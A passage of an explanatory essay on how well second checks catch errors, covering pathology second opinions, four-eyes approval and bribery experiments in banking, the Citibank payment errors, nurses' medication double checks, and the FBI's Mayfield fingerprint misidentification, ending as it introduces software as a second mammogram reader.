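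The bottom two rows show the drawback of disclosure. Non-blinded pathologists agreed more often, including on wrong answers. The table's figures imply that about nine in every 100 non-blinded groups were unanimous and wrong, compared with about six in every 100 blinded groups. The third pathologist also felt more confident after agreeing with the first two. In a clinic, disagreement prompts further tests or another opinion, so agreement on a wrong diagnosis can end the investigation too early, much as a copied recall bypasses arbitration in mammography.

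Disclosing the first diagnosis may do more harm when the second pathologist is better than the first, which is the usual reason for consulting an expert. Suppose that in the invented example only the specialist is right in 55 of the disputed cases and only the first pathologist in 25. A specialist who adopted the first diagnosis in a quarter of these cases would lose about 14 correct diagnoses and gain about six. But specialists may defer less to generalists than to one another. Neither study shows whether they do, because the earlier diagnoses also came from dermatopathologists.

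It is also unclear whether the influence is stronger or weaker in everyday work. AJMC's *Second Opinions Likely Influenced by Initial Dermatopathology Diagnosis* (2022) gives three reasons why the trial's researchers think they may have underestimated it: some readers may have kept notes from the first phase, people may be less easily influenced in a test, and the participants were highly trained. But in the University of Washington's *Pathologists giving second opinions are influenced by knowledge of first diagnosis*, Kerr suggests the effect may have been so large because the cases were unusually difficult. A pathologist is less likely to abandon an obvious diagnosis. Kerr also says, however, that difficult cases are the ones that most need a second opinion.

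### Why pathologists want the first report

Kerr and colleagues surveyed 151 dermatopathologists, 85% of whom preferred to receive the first diagnosis when giving a second opinion. But about half of the breast pathologists in Elmore and colleagues' research said they usually hide their own diagnosis from the colleague they consult.

The best argument for sending the report is that it may contain information the slides do not. Ruifeng Guo, a pathologist at the Mayo Clinic, told MDedge that the report is sometimes critical to the second opinion and that whether to read it should depend on the case. The value of clinical context is well documented. In *The Influence of Clinical Information in the Histopathologic Diagnosis of Melanocytic Skin Neoplasms*, a panel of pathologists agreed unanimously on 36 of 99 skin lesions from the slides alone and on 51 once they had clinical information. The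 information clearly affected their judgement, though the increase in agreement does not prove that their diagnoses became more accurate.

However, a laboratory can share the patient's history and the appearance of the lesion without revealing the first pathologist's conclusion. It can also say which slide or feature is causing difficulty to focus the consultation, although a pointed question may hint at the answer.

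Consultants also need to know when they are contradicting the first pathologist, as Nima Mesbah Ardakani, a dermatopathologist in Perth, argues in The Medical Republic's *Should doctors be blinded to first opinions?*. If the two diagnoses would lead to different treatment, the second report has to be especially clear about its conclusion. The first pathologist may also have noticed something that the second overlooked. Both are good reasons to read the first report, but the consultant can form an opinion before reading it.

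A less creditable motive is the wish to support a colleague. Elmore told The Medical Republic that clinicians who know the first diagnosis say they are more inclined to agree with it, partly to avoid upsetting the person who made it. Agreement given out of politeness doesn't help the patient, but the first pathologist may welcome it, since 62% of the pathologists in a survey cited by Piepkorn and colleagues thought second opinions protected them from malpractice suits.

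### Recording a diagnosis before reading the first

Kerr and colleagues propose a compromise in which the second pathologist examines the case without knowing the first diagnosis, and the two discuss it if they disagree. Elmore likewise recommends looking at the slides "at least initially" without the first report. Mesbah Ardakani and colleagues in Perth already work in this order.

Most dermatopathologists come close to this compromise. In Kerr and colleagues' survey, 77% said they usually read the first diagnosis after examining the slides but before settling on their own diagnosis. Another 11% read it before looking at the slides, and 11% only after finalising their diagnosis. The 77% could adopt the compromise by writing down a provisional diagnosis before opening the report.

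Neither Kerr and colleagues nor the randomised trial tested the compromise. The trial's readers did give a blinded diagnosis and later see a colleague's, but at least a year passed in between and they did not know the slides were the same, so they never had to weigh their own recorded diagnosis against someone else's. A pathologist who has just written down a diagnosis might defend it too stubbornly, or might give way as readily as the trial's readers did.

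The written diagnosis would be useful either way, because it records any disagreement. In Kerr and colleagues' study, blinded groups gave three different diagnoses 9.4% of the time, twice as often as non-blinded groups. In such cases, the patient's doctors ought to know that the diagnosis is uncertain, even if the pathologists later agree on one.

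## Four-eyes approval in finance

In four-eyes control, the person approving a payment can nearly always see what the first person entered, so the check is usually not blinded. Two large mistakes at Citibank show how an error can get through it. The control is also meant to make dishonesty harder, but in experiments a second decision-maker reduced bribery in some cases and increased it in others. In a study of Swiss banks, loan officers seemed to do their work differently when they knew a colleague would review it.

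### One prepares, another approves

In a typical payment system, the maker enters the recipient's name and account number, the amount and the date, and attaches the invoice or instruction. The system holds the payment until a checker, using a separate login, compares the entries with the invoice or instruction and approves or rejects the payment. The software should not let anyone approve a payment they entered.

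Other duties need separating too. If one employee can add a supplier to the approved list, enter its invoices and reconcile the account, the checker's approval is the only obstacle to paying a supplier that doesn't exist. Similarly, in lending, a loan officer who deals with the customer proposes a credit rating or a loan, and a credit officer who doesn't deal with the customer approves it.

The checker sees the maker's entries because approving a payment means taking responsibility for that particular payment, which requires looking at it. Reading a completed form is also quicker than filling in a new one. But a checker who has seen the maker's entries may conform to them, a risk familiar from second readings in radiology and pathology.

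Hiding the maker's entries from the checker would do little to stop fraud. If the invoice is false, a checker who works from it will reach the same wrong answer as the maker, whether or not they see the maker's entries. To catch a dishonest colleague, the checker needs information that the colleague does not control, such as confirmation from the supplier.

### Two people to direct a bank

Bank supervisors have long treated the four-eyes principle as a basic safeguard. In a 1997 guideline, the Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, advised licensing authorities to check that a new bank would follow the principle, for example through separate functions, cross-checking, dual control of assets and double signatures (quoted in Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015, *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*).

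European law applies the four-eyes principle to a bank's top management. Under Article 13 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2013/36/EU* (2013), authorities may license a bank only if at least two people effectively direct its business. Guidelines from the European Banking Authority (EBA, 2012) cite the same requirement in an earlier directive, from 2006.

A dispute over the French group Crédit Agricole clarified who can serve as one of the two people who effectively direct a bank. Several of the group's regional banks wanted the chairman of the board to fill one of these positions as well. The European Central Bank (ECB) accepted the candidates as chairmen but not in the second role. In the ECB's view, as the law firm Elvinger Hoss explains in *Incompatibility*, the people who effectively direct a bank must have executive functions, which differ from the board's supervisory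 ones. The EU's General Court upheld the decision in *Joined Cases T-133/16 to T-136/16* (2018). A chairman with both roles could have ended up supervising their own management of the bank.

Banks decide in their internal rules which transactions need a second approval. Article 13 does not require two people to approve each payment or loan.

### How loan officers respond to a review

Brown and colleagues studied how four-eyes approval affects the first person's work. They analysed 10,568 credit ratings that 580 loan officers at six Swiss regional banks proposed for 3,661 small businesses between 2006 and 2013. A credit officer had to approve 8,188 of these ratings. Loan officers knew in advance which ratings needed approval, because that depended on their rank and the amount the bank stood to lose.

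All six banks used the same rating model. It first calculated a score from the firm's accounts, age and repayment history. The loan officer then answered seven questions on topics such as management quality, using grades such as "below average", "average" and "above average". The model combined both parts into a rating from 1 (most likely to default) to 8 (least likely). The loan officer could override the result, but had to file a report giving reasons. If the rating needed approval, a credit officer reviewed the whole file and could change it.

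Loan officers' pay and promotion depended partly on how much they lent, but credit officers' did not, so loan officers had a reason to want higher ratings than credit officers did.

Brown and colleagues measured the loan officer's influence by comparing each proposed rating with the one the model would have produced if the officer had answered "average" throughout and made no override. Proposed ratings averaged 0.28 of a notch above this neutral rating when they needed approval, and 0.06 above it when they did not. After adjustment for differences between clients and between loan officers, the gap was about 0.20 of a notch, as if a review led loan officers to raise one rating in five by a full notch.

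Credit officers reversed only part of this, lowering ratings by 0.12 of a notch on average and leaving the reviewed ratings about 0.16 above neutral. Ratings that a second person reviewed were therefore more generous than ratings that no second person reviewed, before any adjustment for differences between clients.

Credit officers also mainly corrected the most visible kind of inflation. They reversed about one in six upward overrides, which come with a written report, but hardly reacted to favourable answers to the seven questions. Experienced loan officers seem to have learned this. The table shows how much higher ratings were when they needed approval, both for loan officers who had completed fewer than about 22 ratings and for those who had completed more.

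| Increase when approval was needed, in notches | Less experienced | More experienced |
|---|---:|---:|
| Whole proposed rating | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Through the seven questions | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Through overrides | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Experienced and less experienced loan officers inflated ratings by about the same amount, but the experienced officers did it mostly where the reviewer was least likely to object. Being corrected did not make loan officers more cautious, since their next rating was no lower than usual.

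Brown and colleagues draw an explanation from Kartik's work in economic theory. If the reviewer expects exaggeration and marks every proposal down, an honest loan officer's clients are rated lower than they deserve, so even honest officers have a reason to exaggerate. How far they go depends on how much they stand to lose if caught. In such a system, the reviewer's corrections are a poor measure of the review's value, because some of the errors the reviewer removes would not exist without the review.

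Earlier sections raised the concern that a first reader of mammograms may look less carefully because a second will follow. These loan officers showed no sign of doing this. They answered "average" about as often, and made overrides about as often, whether or not a colleague would review the rating. Their interests differed from the reviewer's, and they used their influence to get the result they wanted.

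It is less clear whether the review improved lending decisions. Two of the banks could supply default records, which covered 3,889 ratings and 161 defaults within a year. Clients whom loan officers had rated above neutral were less likely to default than others with similar accounts, by about as much with a review as without one. So the loan officers apparently knew something useful, and those under review did not inflate ratings at random. The credit officers' corrections had no detectable relation to who defaulted. With so few defaults, the study could have missed a modest benefit, and it did not measure whether the prospect of a review deterred outright fraud.

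The evidence that the review caused the inflation is also weaker than the size of the study suggests. Nobody randomly assigned ratings to review, and most of the comparison is between banks that nearly always required approval and banks that nearly never did, which may have differed in other ways, such as how they paid their staff. At the only bank with large numbers of both reviewed and unreviewed ratings, the estimated inflation was 0.09 of a notch and not statistically significant. It rose to 0.16 and became significant when the researchers stopped adjusting for the loan officer's experience and gender, but experience was closely tied to who needed approval there. The results fit strategic behaviour well, particularly the experienced officers' choice of method, but they do not prove that the review caused the inflation.

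### Whether a second person makes bribery harder

Four-eyes rules are meant to prevent bribery as well as milder forms of gaming, such as inflating a credit rating. The theory is that two people are harder to corrupt than one. If each would take part in a corrupt deal half the time, and they decide independently, both will agree only a quarter of the time.

Researchers have tested the four-eyes principle with laboratory games in which one player can pay another for a favour that harms outsiders. In an experiment by Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, the second person was on the briber's side, as when a company requires two employees to approve a payment. Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, explains that both potential bribers had to agree before an official received a bribe, and that they could not communicate. The second briber made no difference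 when participants played only once, but there were fewer bribes when they played repeatedly.

The one-shot result is more surprising, because a veto should reduce bribes even in a single round if both people decide as they would alone. Either the experiment was too small to detect the reduction, or people are more willing to pay a bribe when someone else must also agree to it.

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, found that adding a second official could make matters worse. In the experiment, which had 192 participants, an official could accept a bribe and then either deliver the favour, at a small cost, or keep the money and do nothing. Some officials decided alone and others in pairs. Members of a pair first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again, and if they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute.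 If they never agreed, the honest option took effect.

Lone officials completed 25% of the possible corrupt deals. Pairs completed 47% when each member received the full bribe, and 42% when they had to split it. The same players met for ten rounds, so an official who delivered the favour could expect more bribes later. Schikora's explanation for the difference is that pairs were better than individuals at recognising this and acting on it.

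Horten, a student at the University of Passau, suspected that communication explained the conflicting results. In an experiment with 177 people, a bribe always required the agreement of two officials, but only some pairs could chat for 30 seconds first.

| | No chat | Chat |
|---|---:|---:|
| Officials who accepted a bribe offered to them | 50% | 52% |
| Both would accept, if they decided independently | 25% | 27% |
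| Both accepted | 25% | 41% |
| One accepted and the other refused | 50% | 21% |

The officials who could not talk made almost independent decisions. Those who could talk were only slightly more willing to take a bribe, but they made the same choice far more often, so the veto blocked fewer bribes. The correlation between the two officials' decisions, the measure used earlier for missed cancers, was about zero without communication and nearly 0.6 with it.

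This was a seminar project that rewarded participants with snacks, and the harm to society was a torn sheet of paper. It also cannot explain all the differences between the earlier experiments, which put the second person on different sides of the deal. Still, it points to a weakness in many real approval systems, where the maker and the checker sit in the same office and work together for years. A bank can make collusion harder by having software assign each payment to a checker the maker cannot predict.

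### Three approvals for one wrong payment

Citibank made its best-known payment error, an honest mistake, in August 2020. The bank was responsible for collecting the cosmetics company Revlon's loan payments and passing them on to the lenders. It was supposed to send them $7.8 million in interest. Instead it sent about $900 million, as Lake (2025) recounts in *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning*, and most of that was the bank's own money.

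Judge Jesse Furman of the federal district court in Manhattan described the approvals in an opinion of February 2021. The interest payment was part of a transaction in which some lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a new one. The easiest way to record this in Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, was to enter it as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and divert the principal to an internal "wash account" so that it stayed at the bank.

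Citibank required three people to approve the transaction, a procedure it called "six-eye" review. The maker and the checker worked for a contractor, Wipro, and the final approver was a senior manager at Citibank. According to the bank's manual, diverting the principal meant entering the wash account in three fields, labelled "principal", "front" and "fund", but the maker filled in only the first.

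All three people believed this was enough. The checker looked at the maker's entries and saw what they expected. The manager received an emailed approval request, which noted that the principal was set to the wash account, and replied that it looked good. Before releasing the payment, Flexcube displayed a warning that money would leave the bank but did not show how much. The staff went ahead because they intended the interest to leave the bank.

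The three approvals at Citibank failed mainly because the approvers shared one false belief about the software, so the third approver added almost nothing. Blinding would probably not have helped, because a checker who filled in the form alone would have left the same two fields empty. Similarly, programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment worked separately but misunderstood the same piece of geometry.

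All three could have recognised that $900 million was the wrong amount without knowing how Flexcube worked. If the system had required the manager to type in how much money should leave the bank, and compared that figure with the amount it was about to send, it would have detected that the two differed by a factor of more than 100.

Staff discovered the mistake the next day, when the maker reviewed the transactions. Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million, arguing that it repaid a genuine debt. Judge Furman ruled in their favour. As Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) notes, the loan had not been due for another three years, and an appeals court overturned the ruling in September 2022.

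### The $81 trillion credit

In April 2024, Citigroup credited $81 trillion to a customer's account when it meant to credit $280. Estrada (2025), in *Citi's $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes*, reports, citing the *Financial Times*, that a payments employee and a second official assigned to check the transaction both missed the error. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the credit went through, and the bank reversed the credit several hours later.

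No money left the bank. Citigroup, which did not confirm the amount, said that the error affected only two of its own ledger accounts and that controls other than the second official's approval would have stopped a payment of that size from going out. Accountants call an approval before a transaction a preventive control and a search for errors afterwards a detective control.

The approval checks failed for different reasons in the two Citi cases. In 2020, the entries looked right to anyone who misunderstood the software. In 2024, the amount was obviously wrong, so the second official either didn't look at it properly or didn't take it in. We don't know which, because the published accounts don't describe what was on the official's screen. An automatic limit on the amount would have caught the 2024 error more reliably than another reader.

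In 2024 the two employees who missed the error had handled the transaction itself, while a third person found it after seeing its effect on the accounts. Another person checking the same form might also have caught the error, but could have been misled in the same way as the first two.

We cannot judge how well approvals work in general from two famous failures, because errors that a checker stops rarely make the news. Lake reports that Citigroup had ten "near misses" of at least $1 billion in 2024 and 13 the year before. In a near miss, the bank processes the wrong amount but is able to recover the money. The figures do not show how many of these transactions had a second approval, or how many other errors checkers caught before processing.

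### Typing the figures again

A checker can retype the important fields instead of reading them. In blind re-entry, the checker types the account number and amount from the original instruction, without seeing the maker's entries. The software compares the two versions and holds the payment if they differ.

Experiments on data entry suggest that entering data twice catches far more typing errors than checking it by eye. Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 students to one of three methods for entering 30 data sheets. One group entered the data once, another also checked the entries by eye against the original sheets, and the third entered everything twice and resolved the differences. Visual checking left about 30 times as many errors as double entry, and was not significantly better than entering the data once.

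The remaining errors gave 66% of the students who checked by eye a wrong value for coefficient alpha, a common measure of how consistently a set of test questions measures the same thing. The value was sometimes off by more than 0.40, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1.

A later experiment is closer to a payment check, because participants looked for errors in someone else's entries. *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods* reports how 412 students tried to find and correct mistakes that researchers had deliberately made while entering 20 data sheets. Double entry was again clearly the most accurate method, though slower than reading the data aloud alone. Reading aloud with a partner was often much less accurate than reading aloud alone, so adding a second person did not in itself improve the check.

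The errors that remained after double entry all arose when students resolved differences between the two versions. They sometimes made the versions match each other without checking the original sheet, and occasionally introduced a new error. The researchers suggest giving mismatches to a new person, much as a screening programme sends disagreements to an arbitrator. In a bank, that person should start from the customer's instruction, not from the two conflicting entries.

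The experiments tested students entering research data, so the results may not apply to payment clerks, and neither experiment measured how often a bank would prevent a loss. The method also takes longer, so it makes most sense for the few fields where a mistake is expensive: the recipient's account number, the currency and the amount. It would very probably have exposed the $81 trillion credit, since a second employee working from the instruction would have typed $280.

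Retyping does not catch a false instruction. If a forged invoice carries a thief's account number, the two entries match and the payment goes through. The checker is more likely to discover the fraud by phoning the supplier on a number the bank or company already had on file.

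## Double checks of medicines and verification of fingerprints

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it, and fingerprint laboratories have a second examiner verify a match. Experts in both fields advise that the second check be blinded, meaning that the second person doesn't know the first person's answer, but that person often does know it. In one children's hospital, only 1% of the required double checks were blinded, and double-checked doses contained about as many errors as doses that weren't double-checked. In a simulation with blinded checks, pairs of nurses caught more errors than single nurses, but only if the nurses were experienced.

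### Working out the dose or being told it

Suppose a child who weighs 12 kg needs 15 mg of a drug per kilogram, or 180 mg. In a blinded check, the second nurse reads the prescription, works out the dose, examines the syringe and only then compares results with the first nurse. In a primed check, the first nurse holds up the syringe, announces the dose and asks the second nurse to confirm it. If the first nurse misread the child's weight, the syringe will still match the announced dose, and a second nurse who compares only the two will miss the mistake.

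Nurses usually call the blinded version an "independent double check", but two nurses can still make the same error. *Independent Double Checks*, a 2019 article from the US Institute for Safe Medication Practices, distinguishes errors by their origin. A slip in mental arithmetic arises within one person, so a colleague who does the sum separately will rarely repeat it, but a confusing label can mislead both nurses even if they don't confer.

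Hospital rules often don't explain the difference between blinded and primed checks. Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson (2026), in *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines*, analysed the policies of 82 English hospital trusts. Of these, 63% required the two checks to be independent, but only 26% explained how to do that or why it mattered. One medication safety officer suspected that nurses often ask "can you check this morphine?" when they should ask "what is this?"

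ISMP cites a 2016 study in which three-quarters of practitioners preferred to check together and only a quarter considered independence essential.

Some double checks are meant to prevent theft as well as catch mistakes. Every policy in Halligan and colleagues' study required a double check for at least some controlled drugs, such as opioids, partly for this reason. As with bank approvals, a count of errors does not measure this benefit.

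### Five thousand doses in a children's hospital

Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 children in a Sydney hospital. Hospital policy required a blinded double check for about 70% of the doses. Observers recorded how the nurses checked each dose, and a reviewer who did not know how it had been checked compared the dose with the child's chart. The reviewer counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, except for mistakes in timing. This broad definition helps explain the high error rates.

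| | Double check required | Double check optional |
|---|---:|---:|
| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Blinded double check | 36 (1.0%) | 7 (0.4%) |
| Primed double check | 3,296 (92.5%) | 409 (25.9%) |
| Incomplete or no double check | 231 (6.5%) | 1,161 (73.6%) |
| Errors per 100 doses with a double check | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses without one | 71 | 37 |
| Odds of an error with a double check, relative to without (95% interval) | 0.89 (0.65–1.21) | 0.71 (0.54–0.95) |

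Where policy required a double check, doses that got one were no safer than doses for which nurses skipped or cut short the check. Only 231 doses were in the второй group, so the confidence interval is wide and a moderate benefit remains possible. The result applies almost entirely to primed checks, in which the second nurse knew the first nurse's result, because the 43 blinded checks were too few to assess separately.

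When the check was optional, the odds of an error were 29% lower if nurses did it, even though nearly all of these checks were primed too. Less experienced nurses were more likely to ask for one, which suggests they asked when they felt unsure. Like the pathologists who requested second opinions on difficult biopsies, they may have been good at recognising when they needed help. But nurses also asked more often when they were not doing several tasks at once, and a nurse with time to find a colleague may make fewer mistakes anyway. The researchers adjusted for multitasking and 12 other factors, but they did not randomly assign the checks.

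Halligan and colleagues cite the study's estimate that the second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check, or 133 nurse hours a day across the hospital. This excludes time spent looking for a colleague. In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook (2026) argues that hospitals should stop requiring these checks and let nurses decide when they need one.

### Results that favour a second nurse

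The wider evidence is mixed and mostly weak. Koyama and colleagues (2020) reviewed 13 studies in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* and rated only three as good quality. One of the three, from a Finnish hospital, found that the odds of an error were 56% lower for double-checked doses. Another measured only how often nurses followed the rules.

The third was a simulation, *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018). The researchers randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to give a simulated patient either a drug that required a double check or one that did not. They planted a wrong dose and a wrong vial in both cases.

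| Planted error | Detected with a single check | Detected with a double check | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong dose | 9% | 33% | 5.0 (0.90–27.74) |
| Wrong drug | 54% | 100% | 19.9 (1.0–408.5) |

ISMP counts this trial in favour of double checks, while Koyama and colleagues describe it as showing no significant association. The estimated effects are large, but with so few pairs the intervals only just reach, or include, no effect. The double check was also tested with insulin and the single check with the sedative midazolam, and nurses may be more careful with insulin whatever the policy. Blinded checks caught both errors more often than primed ones, but the kind of check was left to the nurses.

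In 1992, Kruse and colleagues reported a much larger trial, of 129,234 doses in three Australian wards for elderly patients. Some of the wards switched between single and double checks. The trial recorded 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with two nurses and 2.98 with one, a difference of about one error for every 1,160 double checks. But it relied on charts and incident reports, which miss most errors. The observers in Sydney found hundreds of errors per 1,000 doses, though they also used a broader definition of error.

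The best results come from pharmacies. ISMP cites two studies in which a second person caught 95% of dispensing errors, and calculates that such a check would reduce an error rate of 10% to 0.5%. But that is a best case, and if two nurses at a bedside catch only a third of wrong doses, as in Douglass and colleagues' simulation, an error rate of 10% falls to about 6.7%.

Telling the checker what to look at can help. In another simulation that ISMP cites, nurses detected 15% of wrong-patient errors with one checklist and 80% with a checklist that prompted them to verify the patient's identity. ISMP therefore recommends double checks for a few dangerous tasks, such as programming an infusion pump, and prefers barcode scanning for confirming the drug and the patient.

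Double checks may work poorly in emergencies. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could still have caught, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses discussed the incorrect step without recognising that it was wrong.

A more recent trial by Westbrook's team tested whether blinding would make double checks work. It took place in simulated wards, with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. Each pair gave some sets of medicines with single checks and others with blinded double checks, in random order. The last column of the table shows what two nurses would have detected if each had done as well as a nurse checking alone and their errors had been independent.

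| Share of planted errors detected | Single check | Blinded double check | Two independent single checks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |

Experienced nurses came close to the figure expected if the two checkers' errors were independent. For less experienced nurses, the adjusted results were practically the same with one check as with two. The blinded checks took about five minutes longer per set of medicines, and Westbrook reports that most nurses considered them impractical on a busy ward.

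### Four examiners and the wrong man

After bombs exploded on trains in Madrid in March 2004, the Spanish police sent the FBI images of a fingerprint found on a bag. An FBI examiner marked seven features of the print and searched by computer through a database covering more than 47 million people. The search listed Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Portland, Oregon, among the possible matches. The examiner compared the prints and concluded that Mayfield had left the one on the bag. A second examiner verified the match, and the head of the unit agreed.

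The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May and held him in secret as a material witness (Ryan, 2006, *FBI Problems Led to Wrongful Terror Arrest*). An expert chosen by Mayfield's lawyers and appointed by the court also confirmed the match. The Spanish police then matched the print to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield had spent 14 days in custody, and the FBI withdrew its identification and apologised.

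*A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, 2006) examines what went wrong in the case. Its chapter *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the Causes* also summarises the conclusions of seven fingerprint experts whom the FBI had assembled. The experts considered the later FBI examinations "tainted" because both examiners knew the first conclusion. They recommended blinded verification for designated cases and more detailed notes at every stage.

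The inspector general put more weight on the similarity of the prints. Mayfield's and Daoud's fingers had as many as ten features in similar positions, an extremely rare coincidence. The computer was designed to find the closest prints in the database, so if the right person was not in it, the search would return the candidates most likely to fool an examiner. A verifier who did not know the first verdict would have seen the same resemblance.

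Mayfield's print also changed how the first examiner saw the print from the bag. After comparing the two, the examiner reinterpreted five of the seven features marked for the search as more like Mayfield's. The original interpretation had been right for four of those five. The examiner eventually listed 15 points of similarity, five of which didn't correspond to anything on Daoud's finger.

Hiding a colleague's verdict does not prevent this kind of error, because the verifier still needs to look at the suspect's print. Verifiers can guard against it by recording what they see in the print from the scene before they look at the suspect's, then explaining any later change to that record. FBI rules did not require such a record. The verifying examiner also did not have to document the reasons for agreeing, and declined to be interviewed. We therefore cannot tell how much of the agreement was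 conformity to the first verdict.

The court's expert knew the FBI's conclusion, and later described finding eight matching features and shifting "toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". Eight matches would have impressed many examiners even without the FBI's opinion. The agreement among four examiners was therefore much weaker evidence than it seemed, because all four compared the same misleading pair of prints and the other three already knew the first one's conclusion.

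The Spanish police caught the error three weeks before the arrest, reporting on 13 April that their comparison was negative. FBI examiners checked the prints again without first asking why the Spanish disagreed, and told the counterterrorism division that they were "absolutely confident". The head of the unit flew to Madrid to explain the FBI's position. The FBI had a second opinion that contradicted the first but no effective procedure for resolving the disagreement.

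### How often a blinded examiner would catch the mistake

Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy and Reliability of Forensic Latent Fingerprint Decisions*, measured how often fingerprint examiners make mistakes. They gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, drawn from a pool of 744 pairs. Some pairs came from the same finger, while others were similar prints from different fingers, selected with the help of a database search.

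The examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of the relevant comparisons of prints from different people. Five examiners made these six errors, and no two of them erred on the same pair of prints. Examiners wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5% of comparisons of prints from the same person, and 85% of them did so at least once.

Several examiners had separately judged the same pairs, so the researchers could infer what a blinded verifier would probably have concluded. Other examiners' verdicts exposed all six false matches and most of the missed matches. This is good evidence that blinded verification would catch most false matches, but six errors are too few to show how often two examiners would both be fooled by prints as deceptively similar as Mayfield's and Daoud's.

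Verifying only matches has the same drawback as reviewing only the most serious biopsy diagnoses. No verifier sees the cases in which the first examiner wrongly ruled out the right person, by far the more common error in this study. A verifier who receives only declared matches also knows the first verdict before opening the file. To blind verifiers properly, a laboratory needs to send them cases in which the first examiner found no match or could not decide, as well as the matches.

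Knowing the first verdict does not always make experts repeat it. In *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage of the ACE-V Methodology*, Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009) gave one group of examiners no background information and another group only a little. They told a third group that the conclusions they were verifying came from an internationally recognised expert. The examiners with background information were more cautious, and gave fewer definite answers and made fewer errors than those without any. Laypeople in a similar experiment were more inclined to follow a wrong suggestion.

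That result differs from the pathology trial, in which experts moved towards the diagnosis they had seen. Fingerprint examiners can answer "inconclusive", which lets them avoid both copying a doubtful verdict and openly contradicting it. They may also have been more cautious because they were taking part in a test. But extra caution can leave a genuine match unused if the examiner answers "inconclusive".

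Examiners who did not know they were being tested seemed more suggestible. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications*, had five experts each re-examine a pair of prints they had declared a match years earlier. A colleague told each expert that it was the pair from the FBI's mistaken identification of Mayfield. Three now said the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one stood by the original verdict. With five experts and no comparison group, the experiment cannot show how common this is, but it shows that experts can abandon a match when they expect it to be wrong.

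### When each checker relies on the other

Conformity affects the second person, but knowing that someone else is checking can make both people less careful. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility when each person feels less accountable, and social loafing when each puts in less effort. A safety officer in Halligan and colleagues' survey worried that "each person relies more on the other person's check than their own".

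In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) considers whether hiring more guards makes nuclear sites safer. Engineers add backup parts on the assumption that one will work if another fails. Sagan argues more broadly that extra safeguards can backfire. They can create new ways for the whole system to fail, as when an additional guard turns out to be a thief. People may also leave the work to each other, and managers who feel protected may take greater risks.

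Westbrook's team found signs of loafing in its simulation. The less experienced nurses detected 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Westbrook also writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect errors when working in pairs than when working alone. This figure appears to describe each nurse's performance, since the pairs together detected more errors than single nurses.

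A double check can still catch more errors than a single check even if each nurse puts in less effort. Suppose a nurse working alone misses a share m of errors, and each nurse in a pair misses a larger share, s. If their errors are independent, the pair misses s², which is greater than m only if s is greater than the square root of m. The less experienced nurses missed 27% when alone, and the square root of 0.27 is 0.52, so each nurse in a pair would have to miss more than about 52% of errors for the pair to do worse than one nurse.

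A rough calculation suggests that they did not become that careless. If they detected 73% of errors alone, 26% more than they did as first checkers, then as first checkers they detected about 58% and missed 42%. A second nurse who independently missed 42% as well would have raised the pair's detection rate to 82%. The actual rate was 67%, so the second nurse caught only about a fifth of the errors the first had missed. Loafing by the first nurse therefore explains only part of the disappointing result, and the rest must come from a weak second check or from errors that both nurses found hard to detect.

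Social pressure can weaken the second check further. In Douglass and colleagues' simulation, some second nurses wrongly reassured or hurried a colleague who had become suspicious. Koyama and colleagues warn that a junior nurse may hesitate to correct a senior one.

The Mayfield case somewhat supports the idea that safeguards make people overconfident. Once three FBI examiners had agreed, the laboratory tried to explain away the Spanish doubts. But the first examiner was already convinced before anyone verified the match, so the FBI might have been just as stubborn with only one examiner. We also have no evidence that the first examiner looked less carefully because a verifier would follow.

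Sagan's strongest claim, that another safeguard can make things worse, has less support here than the claim that it can add very little. If required double checks caused more errors than they prevented, removing them should make patients safer. Westbrook cites an American children's intensive care unit that removed them for high-risk medicines. Over 40 months and 4,417 patients, the unit found no significant change in reported medication errors, length of stay or deaths. Because staff report only a fraction of their errors, the unit could have missed a modest change in either direction. The nurses did save time, since a single check took about two minutes and a double check took almost ten.

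## Software as the second reader of mammograms

Screening programmes can replace one of the two people who read each mammogram with software and find about as many cancers, with roughly half the human readings. The software also flags cancers that both people would have missed. But people still settle disagreements between the software and the human reader, and in a large British study they dismissed most of those flags.

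### Separate reading, sorting and marking

Mammogram software scores how suspicious the images look, and many programs also draw boxes around suspicious spots. A case is flagged if its score is above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more cancers but causes more false alarms.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways of using such a program.

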